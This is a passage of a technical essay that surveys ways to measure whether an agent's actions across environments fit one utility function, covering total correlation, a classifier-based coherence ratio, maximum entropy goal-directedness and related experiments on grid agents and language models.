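Mutual information is never negative, conditional or not, so the last term cannot increase the right-hand side. This proves the bound, which is a case of the data processing inequality. Swapping the two actions shows that $I(A_2; U)$ is also an upper bound.

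For the robot that errs one time in ten, each action shares 0.53 bits with the preference, and the two actions share 0.32 bits with each other. The difference of 0.21 bits is the information the first action adds about the preference once the second is known.

Two actions can share no more information than the less informative one shares with $U$. If the robot moves at random in one maze, its action there reveals nothing about its utility function, and so nothing about its actions elsewhere, however purposeful those are. The bound also provides a check on the model, because if two actions share more information than one of them shares with $U$, something besides the utility function must connect them.

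A similar calculation works for any number of actions. The entropy of each action is $I(A_i; U)$ plus the entropy that remains once we know $U$. The same holds for all the actions taken together, and since they are independent given $U$, their remaining entropies simply add up. These terms cancel in the total correlation, which leaves

$$\sum_i I(A_i; U) - I(A_1, \dots, A_n; U)$$

Total correlation is therefore the overlap in what the actions reveal about the utility function. Counted separately, the robot's actions in ten mazes provide a total of 5.3 bits about its preference, but a preference between red and blue contains only 1 bit, so at least 4.3 bits must be repetition.

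### When something else connects the actions

The bound also holds in cases like the juggler's, with the state of the world $S$ in place of $U$. Harder, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) derived it for pairs of agents in *Two Agents Acting as One*, where they define coordination as the mutual information between the two agents' actions. If the agents choose their actions independently given the state, coordination can't exceed the information that either agent's action carries about that state.

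Harder and his co-authors simulated pairs of agents that moved around a grid and had to end up in two neighbouring cells at its centre, without ever entering the same cell. In some pairs each agent had its own controller, and in others a single controller chose both moves. They computed good policies under different limits on how much information about the agents' positions the controllers could use. With separate controllers, coordination fell towards zero as the available information did, and it never came close to the theoretical limit.

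With a single controller, coordination rose as the available information fell towards zero. In grids only one cell wide, coordination reached the maximum of 1 bit. In a row of six cells, for example, the agents always moved in opposite directions, with only a slight bias towards or away from each other. The controller had built this pattern into both agents' moves, regardless of their positions.

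Harder and colleagues measured this kind of connection with $I(A_1; A_2 \mid S)$, the information that the actions still share once we know the state. It is always zero for separate controllers, and it was almost zero for the single controller when its policy was optimal. The pairs with a single controller shared the most information when they performed worst, although their goal was the same throughout, so more mutual information doesn't mean that agents serve their goal better.

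The corresponding quantity for utility functions is $I(A_1; A_2 \mid U)$, which we assumed to be zero. It is positive if a robot makes related mistakes in different mazes. For example, on some days a dirty camera might make it miss balloons on the left in every maze. The two actions can then share up to $I(A_1; U) + I(A_1; A_2 \mid U)$ bits, and an observer who sees only the actions cannot tell how much of the shared information comes from the utility function.

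### Three choices among three options

We can apply this to the three pairwise choices among $a$, $b$ and $c$ that can form a cycle. Suppose the agent always picks the option it prefers, and the observer considers all six rankings equally likely.

| Ranking, best first | $a$ or $b$ | $b$ or $c$ | $c$ or $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ |
| $a, c, b$ | $a$ | $c$ | $a$ |
| $b, a, c$ | $b$ | $b$ | $a$ |
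| $b, c, a$ | $b$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| $c, a, b$ | $a$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| $c, b, a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $c$ |

In each environment, three of the six rankings lead to one option and three to the other, so each choice has an entropy of 1 bit. The six rankings produce six different patterns of choices, so the joint entropy is $\log_2 6 = 2.585$ bits. The total correlation is $3 - 2.585 = 0.415$ bits. Three independent coin flips could produce eight patterns, and the two that no ranking produces are the cycle and its reverse.

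Any two of the choices share only 0.082 bits of information. If the agent picks $a$ over $b$, then $b$ is probably low in the ranking, so the chance that the agent also picks $c$ over $b$ rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Most of the total correlation comes from the information that these two choices together give about the third, between $a$ and $c$. They determine it in two of the six rankings and leave both outcomes equally likely in the other four, so on average they remove 1/3 of a bit of uncertainty. Adding 0.082 and 0.333 gives the total correlation of 0.415 bits.

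An experimenter who measured mutual information one pair of choices at a time would miss most of this structure, and even the sum over all three pairs is only 0.245 bits. However, the experimenter could still work out from the probabilities for each pair that cycles never happen. Call a choice "clockwise" if the agent picks $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, or $c$ over $a$, and "anticlockwise" otherwise. Two choices match if they go in the same direction. With three choices, either exactly one pair matches or all three pairs do, which makes a cycle. The average number of matching pairs is therefore $1 + 2P(\text{cycle})$. Each pair matches with probability 1/3, so the average is 1 and the probability of a cycle must be 0.

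Mistakes weaken the dependence quickly. If the agent picks the wrong option one time in ten, independently in each environment, the total correlation drops from 0.415 to 0.12 bits, and each pair of choices shares only 0.033 bits. Cycles then occur 9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for coin flips. These figures describe the range of agents the observer considers possible. A single agent produces one pattern of choices, which has no entropy, so scoring it requires a different measure.

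### What the claim requires

A shared utility function makes an agent's actions in different environments statistically dependent only if the observer is uncertain about the function, the actions vary with it, and what one action reveals about it helps predict the other. Suppose the agent chooses between $a$ and $b$ in one environment and between $c$ and $d$ in another. If all 24 rankings of the four options are equally likely, neither choice gives any information about the other, even though one ranking determines both.

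Whether one choice is informative about another can depend on the prior. If $a$ and $c$ are sweet while $b$ and $d$ are sour, an observer who thinks some agents have a sweet tooth will learn something about the second choice from the first. The agents' options and rankings are the same as before, but the mutual information is now positive.

Resources can also connect choices that otherwise have little in common. In *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth describes a company with a shop in upstate New York and an assembly line in Shenzhen. The cashier doesn't need to know how the assembly line works, but if one of its stations starts to cost 10 cents more per item, the cashier has to charge about 10 cents more. Someone who sees only the shop's price can therefore learn something about the factory's costs.

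Dependence between actions doesn't prove that they serve a shared utility function. A robot that turns the same way in every maze gives a full bit about its next turn to an observer who doesn't know its habit, even if it prefers neither balloon. But if the model predicts that the choices of many agents will depend on each other, and they turn out to be independent, some part of the model is wrong. The agents may be following different utility functions in different environments, or the observer may have started with the wrong prior.

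## How can a measure built on probabilities score a single agent?

Mutual information and total correlation are properties of a probability distribution, and one robot with a fixed policy does not define one. Total correlation is 0 for a robot that touches red in all ten mazes, and also for a robot that follows a fixed but haphazard list of targets, red in some mazes and blue in others. It stays at 0 if the robot makes independent mistakes in each maze, because it can be positive only if some varying factor affects several actions.

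### A prior or a population

One way to get the probabilities is to draw the utility function from the observer's prior, which is how the three choices among $a$, $b$ and $c$ came to have a total correlation of 0.415 bits. That number depends only on the prior, the environments and the assumed planner, so we can calculate it before building an agent. It is useful for choosing environments, since it measures how strongly the choices of an agent with a single utility function would predict one another. But it is the same for every agent the experimenter might test.

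The experimenter can instead observe a population, such as many people or many copies of a neural network trained from different random starting points, and estimate the total correlation from their behaviour. The result then describes the population rather than its individual members. Suppose half the robots in a batch touch red in every maze and the other half touch blue. The actions in any two mazes then share 1 bit of mutual information. In a second batch, half the robots touch red in odd-numbered mazes and blue in even-numbered ones, and the other half do the reverse. The actions in any two mazes still share 1 bit, although no robot in this batch has a stable preference.

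### The pointwise score

To score one agent, we can keep the prior and ask how well it predicts the pattern of actions that the agent actually produced. The pointwise score is

$$s(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \log_2 \frac{p(a_1, \dots, a_n)}{\prod_i p_i(a_i)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the pattern if the agent uses one utility function, drawn from the prior, in every environment. The denominator is its probability if the agent uses a new draw from the prior in each environment. A score of 3 bits means that the pattern is eight times as likely with a shared utility function as with separate ones, and a negative score means that it is less likely. The total correlation is the average score over all patterns, weighted by their probabilities under a shared utility function.

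For two variables, this is pointwise mutual information, which computational linguists use to find words that tend to occur together. *Two Multivariate Generalizations of Pointwise Mutual Information* (Van de Cruys, 2011) extends the idea to three or more variables. The software library Syntropy computes a score of this kind for each sample, under the name "local total correlation".

In the three pairwise choices, each of the six rankings produces its own pattern, so a consistent pattern has probability 1/6. Three separate draws would produce it with probability 1/8, so its score is $\log_2(8/6) = 0.415$ bits. No ranking produces a cycle, so a cycle has probability 0 and scores minus infinity.

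That is too harsh for an agent that sometimes slips. If the agent picks the wrong option one time in ten, independently in each environment, each consistent pattern has a probability of 0.152 and scores +0.279 bits, while each cycle has a probability of 0.045 and scores −1.474 bits. The penalty is larger than the reward because six of the eight possible patterns are consistent, which makes the test easy to pass. A single consistent triple is only 1.2 times more likely under a shared utility function than without one. Ten consistent triples, on unrelated sets of options, raise the ratio to about 7.

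The balloon mazes provide stronger evidence, because only two of the 1,024 possible patterns are perfectly consistent. The table gives scores in bits for a robot that the observer thinks is equally likely to prefer red or blue. The last column is for an observer who considers every error rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, as Orseau and colleagues do.

| Red balloons in ten mazes | One mistake in ten | Three mistakes in ten | Unknown error rate |
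|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +7.48 | +3.85 | +6.54 |
| 9 | +4.31 | +2.63 | +3.22 |
| 7 | −2.03 | +0.23 | −0.37 |
| 5 | −7.37 | −1.26 | −1.44 |

A robot that touches red seven times out of ten counts as incoherent if we expect one mistake in ten, and as very slightly coherent if we expect three. The score therefore depends on the error rate we assume as well as on whether one utility function fits the behaviour.

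We can also use scores like these to check for a change of goal. Orseau and colleagues drew a path on which their simulated robot first heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. This path is about $2^{89}$ times more probable under a model that allows the goal to change than under a model with one goal throughout. Its probability under their mixture of goalless "device" rules lies between the two. Someone who compared the device rules only with the single-goal model would wrongly conclude that the robot had no goal.

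### How the prior changes the score

Two equally consistent robots can get very different scores. Suppose the observer is 99 per cent sure that a robot prefers red and expects it to make one mistake in ten. A robot that touches red in all ten mazes scores only 0.11 bits, because preferences drawn separately for each maze would nearly always favour red too. A robot that touches blue in all ten scores about 24 bits, because separate draws would almost never favour blue ten times running, while a single preference shared across the mazes requires only one unlikely draw.

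A high score therefore partly measures surprise, and an observer who already knows what an agent wants cannot use the score to confirm that the agent is coherent. An even prior over red and blue avoids this problem, but richer outcomes seldom have an obvious even prior. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on how optimal policies behave, similarly concludes that the behaviour one should expect from them seems to depend on one's prior beliefs about the reward function.

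Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a measure that uses description lengths instead of random draws. As Xu and Rivera explain it, a policy scores highly if some utility function has a short description but every policy that does at least as well by that function needs a long description. The measure can score a single policy without a population, but no algorithm can compute the score exactly, because finding shortest descriptions is uncomputable.

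### Comparing a policy with random choice

Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto proposed a measure that one can at least estimate, in a post that Xu published as dx26 (2024), *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. They define the coherence of a policy $\pi_0$ as

$$C(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random actions})}$$

The numerator is the probability of getting the agent's policy if we draw a reward between −1 and 1 for every transition between states, work out which policies are optimal, and pick one of them at random. The denominator is the probability of getting it if we pick an action at random in every state. With ten states and four actions there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic policies, so the denominator is about one in a million. A policy with $C = 4$ is four times as likely to be picked the first way as the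 second.

This measure tests coherence across the states of one environment, whereas the example above tested it across mazes. To measure coherence across environments, we would have to draw a single reward function over outcomes that the environments share. If we drew separate rewards for the transitions in each of three mazes, the ratio for all three would be the product of the ratios for each maze, and a robot that pursued a new goal in every maze could score as highly as one that always pursued red.

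Random actions are also a weak baseline, and MEG, which measures how well a utility function predicts a policy, uses them too. In the grid of Orseau and colleagues, one robot runs in circles for 25 steps. Their goal model predicts its actions only slightly worse than random choice does, by about 4 bits, but 28 bits worse than the device rules, which describe this kind of habit very well.

### Reading the ratio off a classifier

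Estimating the numerator by brute force would take an enormous number of draws, because very few reward functions make any given policy optimal. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore turn the problem round. They flip a fair coin for each policy in a training set, solving a random reward if it lands heads and choosing random actions if it lands tails. A classifier then learns to estimate the probability $q$ that a policy came from a random reward, from the policy and the environment alone. By Bayes' theorem, an ideal classifier returns

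$$q = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward}) + P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random actions})} = \frac{C}{C+1}$$

so $C = q/(1-q)$. An output of 0.5 means a ratio of 1, and an output of 0.8 means a ratio of 4, or 2 bits.

This works badly if the two kinds of policy are too easy to tell apart. All the outputs are then close to 0 or 1, where a tiny error in $q$ changes the ratio greatly. An output of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, while 0.999 gives 999. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) reports a related failure when a classifier has to distinguish data from uniform noise. As the number of dimensions grows, almost no noise falls near the data, and the estimates fail. Xu, Ngo and Soto suggest inserting intermediate kinds of policy and multiplying the ratios between neighbours, which keeps each comparison difficult enough to be informative.

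Another version of the measure favours simple goals. It draws a number $k$ between 1 and the number of transitions, gives random rewards to $k$ transitions and leaves the rest at zero. On average, about half of the transitions carry a reward. A stricter version would reward only one transition each time, but most policies would then score 0, because most are not optimal for any reward that sparse. Comparing sparse rewards directly with dense ones measures how simple a policy's goal is, given that the policy looks like the product of some goal.

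The definition counts only exactly optimal policies, which no real agent follows in a complicated environment. Xu, Ngo and Soto propose to include policies that do nearly as well as the best one, but this means also choosing how close a policy must come to count.

### Results in random environments

The first test, described earlier, used 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. The rewards were sparse, the discount factor was 0.9, every action had a deterministic result, and in every state at least one action left the agent where it was. The best predictor was the number of self-loops, meaning states in which the policy stays put. Next came the number of states within one step of those the policy visits, followed by how long the policy takes to settle into a loop. Combining the features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better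 than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features.

Policies computed from rewards stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. This agrees with *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which proves that, under certain conditions, policies with the highest long-run average reward tend not to settle in any given state.

However, the classifiers could not reliably tell sparse rewards from dense ones, and the method also had trouble in less structured environments. When Xu, Ngo and Soto made the results of actions random and solved 10,000 reward functions, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. They concluded that the optimal policies were spread roughly evenly, which would put most ratios near 1. But the test was not very sensitive. If these environments also had a million possible policies, one with a ratio of 10 would have had only about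 a 10 per cent chance of appearing.

### Results in Taxi

Xu then tried the method in Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The game has 500 states and six actions, so Xu approximated optimal policies through trial-and-error training. Xu trained fifty policies on random rewards given only in final states and fifty on random rewards given everywhere, with 1,000 episodes for each policy. A classifier could then tell the two groups apart.

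Xu next had the classifier rate policies it had not seen. Some had been trained in the ordinary way on the game's reward. Others were copies of these in which Xu had scrambled 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which makes them fail Wentworth's test for long-range goals. The scrambled policies got lower ratings, as Xu had hoped. But the ratings of ordinary policies also began to fall after about 10,000 episodes of training. More training on the same task should not make a policy less coherent, so the classifier was probably responding to how long a policy had trained as well as to its goal. Xu also worried that rating a policy might take about as much computing power as training it.

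Xu and Rivera did not get the same encouraging result in their later paper, presented at a NeurIPS workshop. There they used a different sparse reward, on 1 per cent of the states, and an ensemble of 40 classifiers, and the scrambled policies got about the same ratings as the originals. They then swapped actions in pairs throughout each scrambled policy, so that the taxi drove north where it had driven south and east where it had driven west. Where the taxi had stayed in place, it mostly still did. The ratings did not change, which Xu and Rivera took as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something like how often a policy leaves the taxi in place.

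The same paper extends the comparison to Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of it on maths problems, using a training signal from either every token (a word or piece of a word) or one random token per text. A classifier given the models' internal activations could distinguish the two kinds of model on a second set of problems. The density of the training signal therefore has a detectable effect on the activations, but the experiment did not test whether the models' choices in different situations fit one utility function.

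### What the ratio adds up

A policy can have a high ratio for two quite different reasons. Its actions may fit together in the way that a shared reward predicts, or each action may simply be one that optimal policies often take. We can separate the two by averaging $\log_2 C$ over policies computed from random rewards. Suppose there are $n$ states with $k$ actions each, and let $A_s$ be the action in state $s$. Every policy has probability $k^{-n}$ under random choice, so the average is $n \log_2 k - H(A_1, \dots, A_n)$. Adding and subtracting the separate entropies gives

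$$\Big[\sum_s H(A_s) - H(A_1, \dots, A_n)\Big] + \sum_s \big[\log_2 k - H(A_s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the total correlation. The second sum measures how far the distributions of the individual actions are from uniform. *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Cook, 2025) proves the general identity for any baseline that draws each variable independently from the same distribution.

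Two rooms are enough to illustrate both terms. In each room, a robot can stay or move to the other one. We draw a random reward for each of the four transitions and assume that the robot maximises its long-run average reward. Depending on the rewards, its best policy is to stay in room $a$ forever, stay in room $b$ forever, or keep moving back and forth. The last column of the table replaces random choice with a matched baseline. This baseline chooses independently in each room but stays as often as the optimal policies do, 35 per cent of the time.

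| Policy | Probability when optimal | Score against random choice | Score against matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in $a$, move from $b$ | 0.354 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| Move from $a$, stay in $b$ | 0.354 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| Always move | 0.292 | +0.22 | −0.52 |
| Always stay | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

Measured against random choice, the optimal policies score 0.42 bits on average. Total correlation accounts for 0.30 bits, and the other 0.12 comes from the policies moving more often than they stay. The robot that always moves gets a positive score only because of this second part. Moving is common among optimal policies in either room, but moving from both is rarer than it would be if the two choices were independent.

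Here too, the scores depend on the prior. If the rewards belong to the rooms instead of the transitions, the robot should always head for the better room. The first two policies then have a probability of 1/2 each and score 1 bit, all of which is total correlation, while the robot that always moves scores minus infinity.

### Do self-loops show that choices fit together?

In principle, a policy can get a high ratio from self-loops alone. Suppose there are ten states, and optimal policies stay put in each with probability 0.05 and random policies with probability 0.25, independently of what they do in the other states. A policy that never stayed put would have a ratio of 10.6, although none of its choices would carry information about the others. The best possible classifier in this case would be a logistic regression on the number of self-loops.

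Logistic regression on the number of self-loops can detect only a difference in averages. If the two groups of policies have the same average, the best-fitting weight is zero and the output is 0.5 for every policy. When the robot in the two rooms is rewarded for being in a room, optimal policies always stay in exactly one room, and random policies stay in one on average. The classifier could not tell the two groups apart there, even though the robot's two actions share a full bit of information.

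So the success of self-loops as a predictor in the logistic classifier reflects only the second term. The first term may still have been nonzero, because the time a policy takes to settle into a loop depends on its actions in several states and could carry information about how those actions fit together. But this time would also increase if policies stayed in the same state less often, and the published accuracies do not separate the two effects.

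Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, describe a simple way to build a matched baseline, which they use to train neural networks that represent images by independent features. They take a batch of samples and shuffle each variable separately across the batch. This keeps each variable's own statistics but removes the connections between variables, as *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019) notes of the same procedure. They then train a classifier to tell real samples from shuffled ones. If $q$ is the classifier's probability that a sample is real, the average of $\log_2 \frac{q}{1-q}$ over the real samples estimates the total correlation.

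To apply this to policies, an experimenter would find the optimal policy for each of several thousand random rewards in one environment, then list the policies as rows, with a column for each state. Shuffling each column separately produces policies that stay put in each state exactly as often as the originals, but each one combines actions chosen for unrelated rewards. The policies must all come from one environment because the same action can keep the agent in place in one environment and move it in another. The original test's 10,000 environments would not be enough, because each has only one policy.

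The classifier would also need to combine actions from different states, since logistic regression on separate actions would return 0.5 for every policy. Any accuracy above chance on new policies would then have to come from how the actions fit together. For a single policy, $\log_2 \frac{q}{1-q}$ would estimate its pointwise score, with the random rewards as the prior. Nobody seems to have run this test on the policies Xu et al. studied.

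## How much predictive accuracy is lost by assuming one utility function everywhere?

Xu, Ngo and Soto's ratio compares how often random rewards and random actions produce a given policy. We can also choose a utility function and measure how well it predicts the agent's actions. If one function predicts them in every environment about as well as a separate function for each environment would, the agent is close to coherent. The difference in accuracy measures how far the agent is from being coherent.

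### Turning a utility function into a prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of this kind for a single environment. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8.

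A utility function alone doesn't predict how often the mouse will make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level, they predict behaviour using the most random (highest-entropy) policy that reaches it, so that they assume nothing beyond that level.

Suppose the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse then has an expected utility of 0.6. Other policies have the same expected utility, such as always going to the cheese when it is on the left but only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right. The most random of these policies goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, whichever side it is on.

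These most random policies all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$. In tasks with several steps, $Q$ also includes the value of what comes later, which we compute backwards from the last step for an agent that keeps choosing in the same partly random way. The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the policy approaches perfect maximisation. If $\beta$ is negative, the policy favours actions with low utility. The policy that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time has $\beta = \ln 2$.

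The next step is to find the $\beta$ whose policy best predicts the agent's actual behaviour, as measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's actions. Finally, we subtract the same average for uniform guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \Big[ \sum_t \Big( \ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{|A|} \Big) \Big]$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For the mouse, the best prediction averages $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$ and guessing averages $-0.69$, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

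When the utility function is unknown, we also take the maximum over a class of candidates, such as all functions of whether the mouse gets the cheese. Only three cases in that class matter (liking cheese, disliking it and not caring), because adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by any nonzero number doesn't change MEG.

For a known utility function, MEG depends only on how much expected utility the policy earns. The logarithm of $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ is $\beta Q(s,a)$ minus a term that doesn't depend on the action, and when the logarithms are added over several steps, these terms cancel except at the start. The mouse that favours cheese on the left earns the same expected utility as the even-handed mouse, so it also scores 0.19, although its behaviour is more predictable. MEG measures how hard it would be to earn that much utility by accident, so it partly measures skill.

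### Results in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Thirty per cent of the time, wind pushes it one extra square up. The goal gives a reward of 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1.

In one experiment, researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and computed the optimal policy for each goal size. They scored each policy against the true reward, and then against the best reward function a small neural network could find.

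| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG for the best function found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. However, the score rises slightly between three squares and four. The other column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does.

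In the first row, the best function the search found scores lower than the true reward, which should be impossible if the network can represent the true reward. The likely reason is that the search can stop at a local optimum, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues mixed random actions into the policy. With 10 per cent random actions, MEG was 2.4 nats for the true reward and 26.1 for the best function found. With 50 per cent, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. MEG for the true reward is probably so low because a random step beside a cliff loses a lot of reward, and MEG for a known function counts only the reward the policy gets. An agent trying hard to reach the goal can therefore score near zero if it is slightly clumsy in a dangerous place.

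### Which variables, and which situations?

MEG depends heavily on which variables the utility function is defined over. If these can include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that every policy is optimal for some reward. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model with utility functions over its own text output would therefore reveal little. An agent that steers towards something nobody thought to measure will get a misleadingly low score.

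The score also covers only situations the agent encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment, and their scores can then differ by any amount. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would still predict behaviour after circumstances change, but they leave this to future work. MEG also requires the ability to run policies in the environment, and it may be infeasible to compute in large environments.

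Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that in a maze with no cheese, every way of moving around gets a MEG score of 0, which is also the highest possible score. They argue that all behaviours are therefore equally directed at cheese. But a score of 0 nats means only that the behaviour is no evidence of a goal, which is correct for a maze without cheese. They raise a similar problem about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, which also scores 0 unless falling in from the left and falling in from the right count as different outcomes.

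Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three goals. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it describes only how well a formal model fits a system. This problem is tolerable when measuring coherence, since the experimenter has to fix the list of outcomes anyway, and new environments can distinguish between some of the possible goals. For example, a maze with cream cheese at one end and bread at the other would help to distinguish a taste for cheese from hunger.

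They also point out that MEG treats the agent as alone. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other does, and the computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) addresses the related question of when a group counts as an agent in its own right.

### Goals against habits

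MEG compares a goal only with uniform guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare goals with device rules. They average the probability of the observed moves over all the goals to get $M_g$, and over all the device rules to get $M_d$. The probability that the robot is an agent is then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

When a simulated robot went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times more probable if it was pursuing a goal than if it was following device rules, which makes the probability that it is an agent 99.9 per cent. Another robot wandered to the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. Although this robot was less efficient, the ratio was higher, at about 100,000, because a longer path through a difficult maze provides more evidence. For a robot that turned whenever it met a wall, the moves were much more probable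 under the device rules.

The method only compares its two descriptions with each other, so it can give a high probability to one even when both predict badly. When a robot moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92 per cent probability that the robot was a device, although both descriptions predicted its moves worse than uniform guessing would have.

The result also depends on the range of rules a device may follow. Orseau and colleagues consider allowing every computable device, with a higher prior probability for shorter programs. One such program consists of a planner and a goal, so the device description can do worse than the agent description by at most the length of the planner. This can make the two descriptions hard to tell apart. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by also penalising slow programs.

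### Performance minus complexity

Kosoy's measure based on description lengths, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) states formally, needs no list of rival habits. It scores a policy by

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U, M} \Big( \min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U, M) \Big)$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces something, $M$ determines the agent's prior beliefs about its environment, and the minimum covers every policy $\pi'$ that earns at least as much expected utility as $\pi$. The second term is the price of describing the goal and the beliefs.

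A policy for playing Go well could get a high score, because it might need a very long program while the rules of the game are short. A utility function that rewards the agent for doing whatever it does takes about as long to describe as the policy, so it gives a score of about zero. A long list of random moves also needs a long program, but Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated policies will usually score low, since some short program will probably do just as well by any simple utility function.

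The minimum is taken over a set that includes the policy being scored, so a computable policy can't score much more than the length of its own shortest program. A short program that finds excellent plans by brute-force search therefore gets a low score. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency, and expects to replace $K$ with a measure that takes computing resources into account.

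This definition already covers many environments, because $M$ can spread the agent's beliefs over all of them. However, the utility function may depend on the agent's entire history, so it can be "red in the first maze, blue in the second", which takes only a few more bits to describe than "red". Changing goals between contexts therefore lowers the score only by the length of the rule for changing them.

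### Language models in grids

Researchers have mostly measured goals in language models with methods other than MEG. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates goals from skill by estimating a model's capabilities in controlled tasks, then measuring how fully the model uses them in a larger task.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, with the best route to a goal square on a grid. They then reflected, rotated or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the share of optimal moves, the randomness of the moves or their distance from the optimal policy.

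Some grids also contained a useless key. The model picked it up in only 17 per cent of runs, but 75 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model collected it 67 per cent of the time. A utility function that values only the goal square would not capture this attraction, but a fitted function could by giving the key some value.

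Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, fitted a function to the same model's behaviour, using 3,194 moves in a single grid with a locked door and a key. They assumed that the model favours moves into states it values, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. The function predicted 45.2 per cent of unseen moves. When the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning first, accuracy fell to 29.2 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four directions. The same method recovered much more structure from an optimal planner's moves, so the method alone probably does not explain the low figures.

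Arghal and colleagues tested a known goal in many grids, and Okcu and colleagues fitted an unknown goal in a single grid. Measuring coherence requires fitting an unknown utility function to behaviour in several environments.

### The loss from sharing one function

Nobody seems to have published such a measure for MEG, but we can construct one from its definition. Let $F_i(U, \beta)$ be the average improvement over uniform guessing in environment $i$ when we predict the agent's actions from utility function $U$ and rationality parameter $\beta$. The loss is

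$$L = \sum_i \max_{U_i, \beta_i} F_i(U_i, \beta_i) \; - \; \max_{U, \beta} \sum_i F_i(U, \beta)$$

The loss is one total minus another. The first total adds up the best fit in each environment when each has its own utility function. Each of these fits is an ordinary MEG score. The second total is the best that one utility function can achieve across all the environments. All the functions must be defined over the same list of outcomes. The loss can't be negative, because the separate functions can be identical.

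Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 in one environment and away from it with probability 0.8 in another. With separate functions, we can say that it likes cheese in the first and dislikes it in the second. Each fit is 0.193 nats, and the total is 0.385. A single function with a single $\beta$ predicts the same probability $p$ of going to the cheese in both environments. The average logarithms then add up to

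$$(0.8 + 0.2) \ln p + (0.2 + 0.8) \ln (1-p) = \ln p + \ln(1-p)$$

This is highest at $p = 1/2$, which is just guessing. The shared fit is therefore 0 and the loss is 0.385 nats, so assuming one utility function loses all the predictive accuracy.

### Why the sign of β matters

The shared fit must use the same sign of $\beta$ in every environment. MEG rates a policy that minimises a utility function as just as goal-directed as one that maximises it, so choosing one utility function, calculating MEG separately in each environment and adding the scores can hide a reversed preference. If the function favours cheese, for example, the mouse scores 0.193 in the first environment with $\beta = \ln 2$ and 0.193 in the second with $\beta = -\ln 2$. The total is 0.385 and the loss appears to be 0, although the mouse's preference has reversed.

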